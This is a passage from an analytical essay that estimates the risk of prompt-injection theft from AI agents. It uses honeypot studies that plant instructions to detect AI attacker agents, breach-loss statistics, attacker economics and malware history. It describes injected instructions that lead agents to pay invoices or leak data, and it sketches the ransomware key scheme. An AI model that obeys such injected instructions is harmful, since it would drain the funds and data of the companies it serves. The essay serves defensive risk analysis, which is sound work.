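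Those 601 requests made up 2.5 per cent of the traffic, and the three addresses were 0.13 per cent of all addresses. By either measure, a serious attack was a small part of the activity the decoy recorded, and a search of web pages would have missed it entirely. Hammouchi and Lenzini sensibly don't generalize from one server to the whole internet. The attack shows that capable thieves are interested in machines that run AI services, but the program was ordinary malicious code rather than an injection, so it can't be added to the counts in section 2.

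Researchers have also used honeypots to look for AI agents among attackers, rather than to measure how often people attack agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set up decoy servers and planted instructions in the login message, the output of common commands, and files. They expected a simple script to ignore the instructions and a human to need several seconds to read them. An AI agent might obey almost at once, and the agents they tested beforehand typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

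Reworr and Volkov's decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential AI agents in about three months. An earlier tally, in *Hunting for AI Hackers*, listed seven that had passed only the injection test and one that had also responded fast enough. Reading these totals as a rate of one in a million would be a mistake, because it compares agents with attempts, and one script can make thousands of attempts. The method would also have missed any agent that resisted the planted instructions. Reworr and Volkov also warn that attackers who go after better-protected targets may use methods that the decoys don't capture.

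Newer decoys fix some of this. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built traps that work even if the attacking agent refuses injected instructions. In one, the agent must write a short record of a change before it can get the credentials, and its writing style helps identify the underlying model. Using such clues and any model name the agent gave, the researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time.

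But attackers can learn to recognise honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI attacker recognised open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its prompt listed the signs of a honeypot, compared with 19 per cent without the list. If skilled attackers recognise honeypots and leave, honeypot data will over-represent careless attackers, as web scans do. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think defenders will probably be significantly worse at detecting attacks by AI agents than conventional attacks. They want existing honeypot operators to start collecting data on agents.

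None of these decoys imitates the most important target here, an assistant that reads a company's email and can pay its bills. Researchers could build one with a plausible inbox and a fake bank account. It would catch people who send the same injection to many companies, but probably not someone targeting a specific real company, who would have no reason to write to a fake one.

### Weigh attacks by harm

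Even a perfect count would give a joke the same weight as an emptied bank account. If all 900 nuisances and 100 serious attacks in the earlier example succeeded, at a cost of $10 per nuisance and $10,000 per serious attack, the nuisances would cost $9,000 in total and the serious attacks $1 million. The serious attacks would make up a tenth of the total but cause 99 per cent of the damage. Observers who saw only the distorted sample of 540 nuisances and 5 serious attacks would still attribute 90 per cent of the damage to the serious attacks.

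So a forecast of harm depends much less on the mix of attempts than on how many serious attacks there are, how often they succeed and how much each one costs. The cost is particularly hard to forecast because real losses are heavy-tailed rather than clustered around a figure like $10,000, so a few extreme events make up a large part of the total.

The usual mathematical model is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest loss under consideration, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

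P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α, for x of at least m.

The exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. Raising the loss threshold tenfold leaves about one-sixteenth as many losses above it when α is 1.2, and about one thirty-second as many when α is 1.5. A lower α therefore means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the average loss is αm/(α − 1).

From this it takes three steps to work out how much of the total comes from the largest events.

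1. Let p be the fraction of events in question, for example 0.01 for the top 1 per cent. The loss that only this fraction exceeds is t = m × p^(−1/α).
2. The losses above t also follow a Pareto distribution, with the same α but starting at t. Their average is therefore αt/(α − 1), which is t/m times the average of all losses.
3. Their share of the total is their share of the events multiplied by that ratio, or p × t/m. Substituting for t gives p^(1 − 1/α).

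The top 1 per cent of events account for 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of all losses, which is about 46 per cent when α is 1.2 and 22 per cent when α is 1.5. If α were 3, the share would be less than 5 per cent. Florêncio and Herley give an equivalent formula, but they define α so that its value is one higher than here.

A short record usually leaves out the most harmful events. The chance that 20 incidents include none from the top 1 per cent is 0.99^20, or 82 per cent. For 100 incidents it is still 37 per cent. With α at 1.2, the top 1 per cent of events cause almost half of all losses, so the average loss across 20 recorded incidents would probably be too low.

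The largest loss so far is a poor guide to how large later losses could be. In a Pareto distribution, the largest of n losses typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α). With α at 1.2, a record with a hundred times as many losses would typically have a largest loss about 46 times as large. Both a mild threat and a very damaging one would usually begin with a run of small losses.

### What breach records show

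There is no comparably long record of losses from hijacked AI agents, so the closest evidence comes from older kinds of computer crime. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) examined 956 events between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States, in which organisations lost control of personal information. It measured each event by the number of identities exposed. Above about 70,000 identities, the sizes followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1.

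That is below 1, so the formula for the top 1 per cent no longer applies and the distribution has no finite average. The number of people is limited, so in practice an average exists, but it depends almost entirely on the few largest events and tends to rise as the record gets longer. Maillart and Sornette calculate that the running total grows roughly as time to the power 1.4, even when events arrive at a steady rate. Doubling the length of the record would therefore multiply the total by more than two and a half. Someone watching the total could easily conclude that attackers were getting worse, even if nothing about them had changed.

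The cost of a breach rises more slowly than the number of identities exposed. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) uses a cost model for its projections in which cost rises as the number of records to the power 0.76. Combining that with Maillart and Sornette's exponent for breach size roughly gives costs a tail exponent of about 0.9, which suggests that costs are also very heavy-tailed.

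This record of breaches is missing small events. Maillart and Sornette point out that criminals had infected millions of home computers, which must have produced a huge number of small thefts that nobody listed. Web scans for injections have the opposite bias, since they easily find trivial cases but can miss serious ones.

They also found that the largest losses from breaches grew with the size of the organisation, roughly as the number of employees to the power 1.3. An organisation ten times as large could expect its worst losses to be about 20 times as large. An AI agent's permissions might matter in a similar way. If an agent can spend at most $500, a thief can't take more than that in payments through it, but an agent with access to the whole customer database could expose every customer's data. The exponent for agents would depend on the limits that companies set, so the exponent for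 breaches can't simply be applied to them.

Edwards and colleagues studied whether data breaches were getting worse, using 2,253 breaches that US organisations had made public between 2005 and September 2015. Of more than 20 distributions they tried, only the log-normal fitted the sizes. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. Like a Pareto distribution, it has a heavy tail, but its average is finite and its most extreme events eventually become much rarer than in a Pareto. Edwards and colleagues say the two tails look the same over the range the data cover. They differ most for breaches larger than any yet seen, which are the ones a worst-case forecast has to estimate.

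The breaches had not clearly grown in size or frequency over the decade. The same was true when Edwards and colleagues looked only at breaches of 500,000 records or more. This contradicted much alarming publicity. The security company Symantec had reported that the number of exposed records rose 493 per cent between 2012 and 2013. Part of that rise came from a single breach, first reported at 200 million records and later at 3.1 million. With the corrected figure, the rise was 282 per cent. Edwards and colleagues then simulated many years of breaches from a model with no trend, and a rise of that size appeared in 17.6 per cent of year-to-year comparisons.

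Their finding covers only public breaches, so it can't rule out growth in undisclosed ones. Harm can also grow while the number of stolen records stays steady. Edwards and colleagues think the damage was probably growing, because criminals were finding it easier to make money from personal information.

*A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) cites more recent industry data, which suggests that losses have become more frequent and more severe, especially the large ones. It also cites a rise of roughly 40 per cent in reported cyber insurance claims in 2024. These figures cover later years than Edwards and colleagues studied, so they don't contradict that study. But they come from industry, and claims can also rise because more companies buy insurance. Losses are therefore probably growing, but it is uncertain by how much.

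There is hardly any record of the very largest losses. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) reports heavy tails in both data breaches and ransomware, but says researchers would need many more catastrophes to test whether catastrophes follow the same pattern. Two of the largest known losses at single companies, the Marriott and Capital One breaches, probably used up insurance cover of $350 million and $400 million. The worst case would be a loss at many companies at once. This is a particular worry with AI agents, because many companies build theirs on the same few models, and an injection that works on one may work on others.

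### Loss surveys and the few answers that rule them

Victim surveys can ask people directly about hidden attacks, but Florêncio and Herley show why they give unreliable estimates when losses are heavy-tailed. If researchers question 1,000 people and apply the results to a population of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate, whether or not the claim is true.

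Such a survey is even less reliable because most respondents have lost nothing. If 2 per cent of 1,000 respondents have been victims, the estimate of losses is based on only 20 answers. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if losses were as unequal as wealth is in the United States, one of those 20 people would account for about half of the estimated total.

This happened in a 2006 identity theft survey by the US Federal Trade Commission, which reached about 5,000 people. The analysts threw out two answers that didn't seem to describe identity theft. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated national loss, making it roughly three times the published figure. The commission's published estimate for 2006 was $15.6 billion, compared with $47 billion two years earlier and $54 billion two years later. Unless losses really fell by two-thirds and then more than tripled, these estimates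 were mostly noise.

Mistakes in these surveys tend to push the estimated total up, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report one below zero. But a small survey with only honest answers will usually underestimate the total, because it is unlikely to reach any of the few people with enormous losses. The same survey method can therefore produce a figure that is much too low one year and much too high the next.

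Florêncio and Herley would discard any estimate published without a median or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are. Their rule is a good one for the surveys of AI agent losses that companies will no doubt publish. It would also help to know how many respondents lost anything and what the total would be without the largest answer.

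## Work out which attacks are worth an attacker's effort

Counts of attacks and surveys of losses both miss much of the serious activity. Another approach is to start from the attacker and ask when a serious attack would pay. Someone who attacks for money needs

targets reached × success rate × value kept per success > cost of the attack + expected punishment

The expected punishment is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the attacker would lose if caught. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) gives a shorter version, in which the average gain must exceed the cost. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and collecting the money.

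Some of these terms can be very small. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) describes a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and took in $2,800. At the rate Herley quotes for pharmaceutical spam, 8 sales per 100 million emails, that is 28 sales at about $100 each. The campaign made a profit only if each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent to send.

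### Turning access into money

For an indirect prompt injection, the targets reached are the agents that read the injected instruction. The success rate is the share of those agents that follow it and have the permissions to carry it out.

Attackers often keep much less money than they gain access to. Herley's example is stolen bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover the fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", who accept the transfer and send the money on in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. The supply of mules therefore limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does, and stolen credentials sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the account. Hijacked computers were cheap too, at $100 to $180 per thousand in developed countries, though ransomware gangs later found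 a better way to make money from such access.

A prankster doesn't need to turn access into money. Herley points out that an attacker who only wants recognition has often succeeded as soon as he gains access. In one case, attackers spent several hours breaking into the accounts of a journalist, Honan, and wiped several of his devices. They took no money, and Honan felt lucky that they hadn't moved on to his bank account. Herley thinks Honan was almost certainly wrong to suppose that they could have profited from doing so.

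This is the main reason to expect mischief before theft with a new technology. A prankster who makes an agent write a silly poem already has what they wanted. A thief still needs an agent that can pay, an account to receive the money and a way to withdraw it before somebody reverses the payment. The prankster also risks less punishment. Some pranksters may not need the attack to work, since people can enjoy the joke in a page's source code whether or not an agent obeys it.

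### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets raises the cost by much less than double. In a targeted attack, the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. An instruction on a public web page is scalable because publishing it costs the same whether ten agents read it or ten million. Studying one company's suppliers and emailing its agent a plausible invoice is targeted.

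A targeted attacker starts at an enormous disadvantage to a spammer. If the spam campaign only broke even, its 350 million emails cost $2,800. Herley calculates that an attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each victim could reach just 386 people for the same money. To match the spammer's return, each hour of work would have to bring in about 900,000 times as much as each email.

Personal details alone can't make up that difference. In one experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16 per cent of people and personalised ones fooled 72 per cent, 4.5 times as many. For the spam campaign, that improvement would have justified spending less than three-thousandths of a cent more on each email. No human labour was that cheap in 2010, and none is now. But an AI model can write the personal details automatically, which makes some targeted attacks more scalable.

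Otherwise, targeted attackers have to find victims who are worth far more than average. Herley says they need value that is concentrated in a few people and visible from outside. Wealth is concentrated, since only 1.8 per cent of Americans have more than the average, so most people aren't worth an hour of a thief's time. The permissions of AI agents may be just as unequal, but a stranger usually can't see them. A company makes that value visible when it advertises that its agent pays invoices. If Herley is right, careful thieves will target agents like that one and ignore most others.

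### Why most vulnerable people escape

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley try to explain why most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year, even though many neglect basic precautions. There are too few attackers for each user to face a determined one who will find the weakest point, though security advice often assumes this. Herley later calculated that even two million attackers would each have a thousand of the world's two billion users to deal with.

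Attackers choose methods that are profitable on average across a population. An attacker who knows a dog's name may occasionally get into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts would yield. People who use their dog's name as a password are safe mainly because most others don't. Florêncio and Herley call this a "sum-of-effort" defence, since the combined effect of everyone's precautions determines whether the attack is worth launching.

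Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out the mathematics for attacks that cost something for each target. Let q be the share of targets that would yield a profit, G the net gain from each of them and C the loss on each of the others. Attacking everyone pays when

qG > (1 − q)C, or equivalently q > C/(G + C).

If 1 per cent of targets are profitable, attacking every target makes money only when the gain from each profitable one is more than 99 times the cost of a failure. When the gain is smaller, the attacker has to select targets and will make mistakes.

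In Herley's main example, G is nine times C, and the attacker can tell a random profitable target from a random unprofitable one 90 per cent of the time. If one person in ten is profitable, the attacker does best by attacking about 82 per cent of the profitable people, so 8.2 per cent of the population become victims. If only one in a hundred is profitable, the attacker does best by attacking 34 per cent of them, or 0.34 per cent of the population. A tenfold fall in the number of profitable targets therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24.

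The same arithmetic works in reverse. If the share of agents that thieves could profitably rob rose from 1 to 10 per cent, the number of victims would rise 24-fold, even if the thieves became no more skilled. This applies to attacks that take some work for each company, but not to an instruction on a public page, which takes no extra work per target.

Variety among the targets also protects them. When Herley splits the profitable targets in the example into 20 groups that each need a different kind of attack, the number of victims falls by a factor of 17. AI agents built on the same model may lack this protection.

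Early attackers also don't know any of these numbers. At $20 an attempt and one success in a thousand, a thief with $10,000 has about a 60 per cent chance of running out of money before the first success. A thief who runs out can't tell a bad method from bad luck. Some attackers may therefore abandon attacks on agents that would have been profitable in the long run, and a single well-publicised theft could bring these attackers back.

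Herley's paper also suggests that competent attackers sometimes choose crude attacks. In a collection of advance-fee scam emails, 51 per cent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 per cent mentioned other West African countries, although many people associate Nigeria with this scam. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but corresponding with each person who replies takes hours. An absurd story puts off the people who would have backed out later, which leaves the scammer with the most gullible. This explanation is plausible, but the figures would also fit scammers who copy one another's scripts.

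A crude injection could work as a similar filter. An agent that obeys a clumsy instruction probably has poor protection, so an intruder who plans to spend days exploring a company's systems might want to find such agents first. But attackers who use the pages to request $5,000 from agents need no follow-up, because the payment completes the theft. Clumsy wording there only lowers the success rate, so it suggests carelessness more than strategy.

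### A forecast about Macs

Security researchers have tried using a model like this to predict when attackers would move to a new target. For years criminals wrote malware for Windows and mostly left Apple's Macs alone. O'Donnell (2008), then at the security company Cloudmark, used game theory to work out when that would change.

Let f be the Mac's share of computers and d the share of attacks that antivirus software stops on Windows. The model assumes that Mac users have no antivirus software, that every Windows user does, and that a hijacked computer of either kind is worth the same amount. An attack on Macs then succeeds in proportion to f, and an attack on Windows in proportion to (1 − d)(1 − f). Macs become the better target when

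f > (1 − d)(1 − f).

Adding (1 − d)f to both sides gives f(2 − d) > 1 − d, so the threshold is

f > (1 − d)/(2 − d).

O'Donnell assumed that antivirus software stopped 80 per cent of new malware, which gives a threshold of one-sixth, or about 17 per cent. This matches the published forecast, which David Harley of the security company ESET quotes in a SecurityBrief UK post (2009), that Macs wouldn't appeal to attackers until they reached "1/6th of the market for client systems". Arce (2016), in *Malware and Market Share*, recounts an example that puts the 80 per cent protection on Macs instead. With Macs at 4 per cent of the market and Windows at 85, Windows remains the better target unless its defences stop more than 99 per cent of attacks.

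The threshold depends heavily on d:

| Attacks stopped on Windows | Mac share at which Macs become the better target |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

Serious Mac malware arrived earlier than forecast. Engadget's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (May 2011) reported on a fake antivirus program that had stolen Mac users' card details and on a kit that let people without technical skill build password-stealing pages for Mac browsers. In April 2012, a program called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs. *Musings* (2012), in the magazine ;login:, put the Mac's share at about 11 per cent at the time, well below one-sixth.

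O'Donnell's explanation was that antivirus software had turned out better than the model assumed. An article that MacSurfer carried that April tested this idea with a recent comparison of antivirus products, in which the worst had detected 93 per cent of samples. That rate lowers the threshold to 6.5 per cent, which the Mac had passed years before. (Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* has O'Donnell putting the threshold at about 6 per cent for a detection rate of 90 per cent, but the formula gives 9.)

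This defence of the model is not very convincing. The best product in the same comparison detected 99.7 per cent of samples, and at that rate Macs would have been the better target with a share of only 0.3 per cent. The Mac share is also uncertain. Securelist put it at just over 5 per cent worldwide in 2011, below even the revised threshold, while a count of visits to popular websites that Engadget cites gave 11.7 to 17.6 per cent in the United States, Canada and some European countries. With such a wide choice of values for both the detection rate and the Mac share, the model could fit almost any outcome.

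O'Donnell admitted that the model leaves out the effort of learning to attack a different system. Buying new malware could also cost hundreds or even thousands of dollars, according to Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*. But either would have delayed the move to Macs, so neither can explain why attackers came early.

Competition among attackers is a better explanation. The model compares the two platforms for one attacker who can have either to himself. In practice, as Herley argues, mass attacks produce so many stolen passwords and hijacked machines that their price falls. As Windows became crowded with attackers, some criminals could have earned more from Macs long before Macs became the better target overall. Similarly, a few thieves could start robbing AI agents as soon as that pays better than what they are doing now, even if people are still the more profitable target overall.

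The assumption that a success is worth the same on either platform matters just as much. O'Donnell told Computerwoche that the model might not work for phones, because a phone and a PC are worth different amounts to an attacker. If a success on the minority platform is worth r times as much, the threshold becomes (1 − d)/(1 − d + r). With d at 80 per cent, the threshold is 17 per cent when the values are equal, 2 per cent when r is 10, and 67 per cent when r is one-tenth. An agent with access to a company's accounts could therefore attract thieves while such agents are still rare, and agents that can only summarise might never attract them.

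Users can also respond to attacks, but O'Donnell's model leaves this out. In Arce's model, users choose a platform partly for its security, and in equilibrium a platform with nine times its rival's share has to be 81 times less vulnerable. On the market shares that Arce quotes for 2016, Windows would have had to be about 150 times less vulnerable than the Mac. That is hard to believe, and people have many other reasons for choosing a computer. Still, a wave of thefts could lead companies to withdraw permissions from their agents, which would reduce the number of targets.

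O'Donnell was right that attackers would come to the Mac. In 2021 Apple's software chief called the level of Mac malware unacceptable, according to Slashdot's *Craig Federighi Says the Mac Has An 'Unacceptable' Malware Problem*. The security firm Moonlock found that the price of basic data-stealing malware for Macs had since dropped from $3,000 to $1,000 a month, according to MacTech's *Moonlock by MacPaw has released its annual macOS Threat Report* (2025). O'Donnell's model was useful for identifying what would attract attackers but poor for predicting when they would arrive.

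### Attackers who don't want money

The Mac's earlier history doesn't fit the profit model. Harley, who had followed Mac malware for nearly 20 years, recalled in the SecurityBrief post that virus writers had paid more attention to Macs before OS X, the operating system Apple introduced in 2001. Macs were then expensive niche machines, but nearly all virus writers were hobbyists, so the return on investment hardly mattered to them. Engadget notes that a successful attack on a system with a reputation for security earns more bragging rights, so a small market can even attract attackers.

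Boredom and curiosity can also make an otherwise pointless attack worthwhile, but they limit how far a hobbyist will go. Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, drew on interviews with people involved in cybercrime and found that much of the work behind it is tedious. Those who rent out attack services have to keep servers running, replace the ones they lose and deal with customers' complaints. Many burn out and leave. The work stops being fun at about the point where it starts to pay, which is a reason to doubt that pranksters will drift into serious crime. But AI could increasingly do this work for them, which would make crime easier for people who find it dull.

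Protesters don't need to make money from an attack either. The site owners who plant instructions to spoil scrapers' data gain only the satisfaction of hindering a company they object to. They have little reason to move on to theft, however capable agents become, but they might well choose more damaging instructions if they became angrier.

Spies want information from particular people, so the average target doesn't matter to them. Around the time of Flashback, other attackers were using the SabPub program to spy on selected Mac users. The Mac's 11 per cent share made no difference to them because the people they wanted to watch used Macs. O'Donnell acknowledged that the model leaves out targeted attacks, citing the computers that control Iran's centrifuges, which are worth far more to a saboteur than "Grandma's PC".

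The profit condition does little to limit which attacks are worthwhile for states. Herley notes that it doesn't constrain an attacker whose gain is infinite or whose cost is zero. No state is quite in that position, but an intelligence agency can spend years on one target, and its staff rarely face arrest at home. Its main limits are skill, access and fear of retaliation. People who want destruction for its own sake don't need to turn access into money, and some of them don't fear punishment. They are usually limited by ability, so tools that make attacks easier may matter more than any change in what agents can pay.

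It is better to use the inequality only for attacks made for money. Giving revenge or secrets a dollar value would extend it to attackers with other motives, but an analyst could then explain any attack by assuming that the attacker valued it highly enough, and the model would predict nothing.

Even there, it is better at predicting which attacks will last than which ones people will try, because criminals can badly overestimate their prospects. Herley gives the example of an attacker who thinks profitable targets are ten times as common as they are, overestimates the gain fivefold and overestimates how well he can tell good targets from bad. He would earn about one seven-thousandth of what he expected. He would presumably give up, but by then his victims would have lost their money.

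### When one term changes

The terms in the inequality multiply one another, so the product stays low if any of them is near zero. Attackers may have many agents to target and an instruction that works, but still stay away because they can't keep the money. Once they can, theft can increase quickly.

Suppose that 900 people plant joke instructions every month, and that another 100 would plant instructions to steal if it paid. Each attempt at theft costs $300, including the expected punishment, and succeeds twice on average. If the thief can keep $100 from each success, the return is $200 and nobody tries. If a new way of moving money raises that to $200, the return is $400 and all 100 start. Serious attacks go from zero to 10 per cent of the total in a month, although nobody's motives have changed. Before the change, the monthly count would have been 900 jokes and no thefts whether an attempted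 theft lost $100 or $100,000.

Real thieves have different costs and skills, so they wouldn't all start at once. The Mac's history suggests a gradual build-up with some sudden jumps. The security company Kaspersky had recorded almost no malicious programs for Apple computers in 2003. The total climbed steadily to about 250 in April 2012, and then one of the programs infected 700,000 machines. The change can also reverse. If agents had to get their users' approval for every payment, the success rate in the example might fall far enough that all 100 thieves would stop, but the 900 jokers would carry on as before.

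## Compare with malware: from pranks to ransomware and sabotage

Hobbyists wrote most of the early viruses, but criminals write most of today's malware, and ransomware gangs collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year. People who predict that playful attacks on AI agents will turn into serious crime usually cite this history. But the pranks could have come first without leading to the crimes, so we have to look at who was writing malware at each stage and what had recently given them a reason to write it.

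### Experiments and jokes

In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at the research company BBN, wrote Creeper as an experiment. The program moved between computers on the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, and displayed a taunting message. Rich Skrenta was 15 when he wrote Elk Cloner, which spread among Apple computers from 1982. It copied itself between floppy disks and showed a poem every fiftieth time the machine started, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A quarter century of tech bugs*. Skrenta called it "some dumb little practical joke" in an interview for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The father of the virus* (2007).

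The Brain virus of 1986 had a more practical purpose. Two brothers in Pakistan reportedly put it in software packages to warn people who copied them, and included their address and phone number. They had much the same aim as the site owners in section 2 who plant instructions to spoil scrapers' data.

Some early viruses did damage. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes one at Lehigh University that infected four disks and then destroyed the computer's file system. It reportedly infected several hundred computers. But none of the viruses in the report made money for its author. The auditors warned that prosecutors might struggle to use the wire fraud law because these cases lacked "the effort to obtain something of value".

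The report was a response to the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread across the internet without any help from users. It exploited two software flaws, guessed passwords, and took advantage of machines configured to trust one another. It kept copying itself until many computers were too busy to do anything else.

Newspapers reported 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the internet. Somebody got that figure by taking an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines had caught the worm and applying it to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated that the worm had infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers and caused between $100,000 and $10 million in losses. The low end of the loss estimate can't be right, because two government laboratories alone estimated their losses at $172,500.

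The worm destroyed no files, but experts told GAO that a few changes would have let it erase them, or alter information without being noticed for weeks. The harm therefore depended heavily on one student's choices, and a count of infected machines would have been the same whether or not the worm did this damage.

### Worms by email

By the late 1990s a worm could reach far more people. Melissa, in March 1999, mailed itself to the first 50 people in a victim's address book and overwhelmed company mail servers. US prosecutors put the damage at more than $80 million. ILOVEYOU, in May 2000, mailed itself to the whole address book, so it usually came from someone the recipient knew, as GAO's *Information Security* explained to Congress. It also overwrote files on the machines it infected. Common estimates of the damage ran to billions of dollars, but they are little more than guesses because much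 of the total was the assumed cost of lost working time.

ILOVEYOU, often remembered as vandalism, also tried to install a program that stole passwords. Its author, Onel de Guzman, admitted twenty years later that he had wanted other people's passwords to get online without paying. He could use a stolen password himself, so this kind of theft didn't require a way to turn access into cash.

### The turn to profit

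Sobig, which spread in several versions during 2003, used the same trick of an infected email attachment. It also installed software that let spammers send email through the victim's computer, which hid where the messages came from. Spam is profitable only when sending it costs almost nothing, so access to other people's computers was valuable. Each version stopped spreading on a preset date, and a revised one usually followed. The attachment trick clearly came from the nuisance worms, but police never caught Sobig's author, so nobody can say whether a former prankster wrote it.

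A few years later, criminals could buy and sell almost every part of an online theft. Franklin, Paxson and colleagues (2007), in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants*, described a shift from a "reputation economy", in which people wrote viruses to impress one another, to a "cash economy". Over seven months of 2006, they recorded 13 million public messages from about 113,000 nicknames in chat channels where criminals traded. The messages contained 87,143 different payment card numbers that passed the standard check for typing errors. About 400 new ones appeared each day, many of them free samples from sellers trying to establish a reputation.

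The market also offered help getting the money out. A thief with stolen bank passwords could hire a "cashier" to empty the accounts and a "confirmer" to pose as the sender of a money transfer. Participants paid one another through Western Union or an online currency called E-Gold, and they also robbed one another. The channels had an automated service that supposedly looked up the credit limit of any card, but when the researchers read its code, they found that it produced an answer without checking anything. They suspected that the administrators used it to collect other thieves' card numbers.

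Franklin and colleagues estimated that the cards were worth $37 million to the thieves. They multiplied the number of cards by $427.50, the median loss in complaints of card fraud to the FBI. This assumes that every card still worked, which is unlikely, but a median is also usually well below the average when losses are heavy-tailed. Adding the bank balances that sellers advertised brought the total to $93 million, but that includes $15.9 million of mortgage balances, which are debts and can't be stolen. The researchers couldn't see private messages, where most deals took place, and Shostack + Friends Blog's *Thoughts on "Internet Miscreants"* (2007) pointed out that they didn't explain how they had chosen the channels. The study is much better evidence that the market existed than of its size.

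Zeus, a kit for stealing online banking passwords, appeared in 2007. In 2010 US investigators announced that a ring of professional thieves using it had tried to steal $220 million and had got away with $70 million, about a third of what they attempted.

By then a thief didn't need to know how to infect a computer. Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, studied services that installed a customer's malware on other people's machines for a fee. They wrote programs that imitated the software these services ran on infected computers, and used them to collect more than a million malware files from four services between August 2010 and February 2011. The operators of 12 of the 20 most common malware families had bought installations this way. In the cheapest regions, mostly in Asia, a thousand infected computers cost $7 or $8, a small fraction of the prices for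 developed countries given in section 4. Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012), in *Manufacturing Compromise*, described a similar trade in tools for infecting computers through web browsers.

### Why ransomware took so long

Attackers use ransomware to lock a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. The idea took 24 years to catch on after somebody first tried it. If nuisance attacks reliably led to serious ones after a fixed delay, it should have caught on soon after that first attempt.

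In December 1989 thousands of people received a floppy disk in the post with a program about the risk of catching AIDS. After the computer had restarted 90 times, the program encrypted the hard drive and demanded a licence fee. The fee was $189 for a year or $378 for life, payable to a post office box in Panama, according to WatchGuard's *Ransomware*. The only people reported to have paid were investigators. Police soon arrested the sender, a biologist named Joseph Popp.

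Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, identified a technical weakness in such schemes and showed how an attacker could fix it. With ordinary encryption, the key that locks the files also unlocks them. If the malware contains that key, an expert can extract it and unlock every victim's files without paying the attacker. Public-key cryptography uses one key to lock and a different one to unlock, so the malware needs to carry only the first. But a victim who bought the second key could give it to all the others. Their solution had three steps.

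1. On each computer, the malware generates a new random key and uses it to encrypt the files.
2. It encrypts that random key with the attacker's public key and erases the original.
3. The victim sends the encrypted random key to the attacker with the ransom. The attacker decrypts it and sends it back, and it unlocks only that victim's files.

The two researchers built a working example for the Macintosh. It was smaller than 7 kilobytes and finished its attack in 12 seconds, but a recent backup would defeat it. They also wrote that viruses had until then been known as "merely a source for disturbance and annoyance".

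They had not solved the problem of payment. In their description, the malware displays the attacker's phone number, which would help the police find the attacker. They suggested that the attacker could communicate through encrypted messages on a public bulletin board, but this would deliver only information, not money. One version of their attack therefore demands a valuable file instead of money. They thought the attack could lead directly to financial losses "if electronic money is implemented".

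Ransomware remained rare for years. A security practitioner writing for the software company Ivanti recalls that none of his or her nearly 800 customers reported it between 1996 and 2005. This is one person's memory, but it fits the rest of the record. From about 2005, a family of programs called Gpcode encrypted files for ransom, sometimes asking for payment in E-Gold. Its early versions used weak encryption that antivirus companies could break, and Gpcode stayed small.

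CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, locked victims' files with strong public-key encryption and demanded about $300 in bitcoin or prepaid vouchers. It spread partly through Gameover Zeus, a network of infected computers that criminals had built to steal from bank accounts. The US Justice Department said CryptoLocker had infected more than 234,000 machines by April 2014, and cited an estimate that victims had paid $27 million in ransoms in the first two months. Researchers who later obtained some of the gang's records estimated that only 1.3 per cent of victims had paid, for a total of about $3 million, but even that was enough to attract imitators.

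The encryption had been public since 1996, and by 2010 anyone could buy infected computers by the thousand. A good way to collect ransoms came last. Bitcoin began in 2009 but took several years to become easy for ordinary victims to buy, and nobody could reverse a payment. Criminals' later choices also suggest that the payment method mattered. According to Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), much crypto crime has moved to stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the dollar, whose issuers can freeze stolen funds. Ransomware gangs still mostly use bitcoin.

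Bitcoin can't be the whole explanation, because CryptoLocker also accepted vouchers. Other criminals had already locked people's screens with fake police notices and collected the "fines" in vouchers. But vouchers suited payments of a few hundred dollars, and no company could have used them to pay a million-dollar ransom. So vouchers were probably enough to start the business, and cryptocurrency then let it grow. Companies also came to depend more on their computers during those years, which made them more willing to pay, and the record isn't good enough to separate this effect cleanly from that of cryptocurrency.

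The Gameover Zeus gang moved from robbing banks to demanding ransoms, using machines it already controlled. Unlike in the earlier stages, the same people were behind both kinds of attack. But they were thieves who had found a second way to make money, and the writers of prank viruses had no visible part in the move.

### What ransomware costs now

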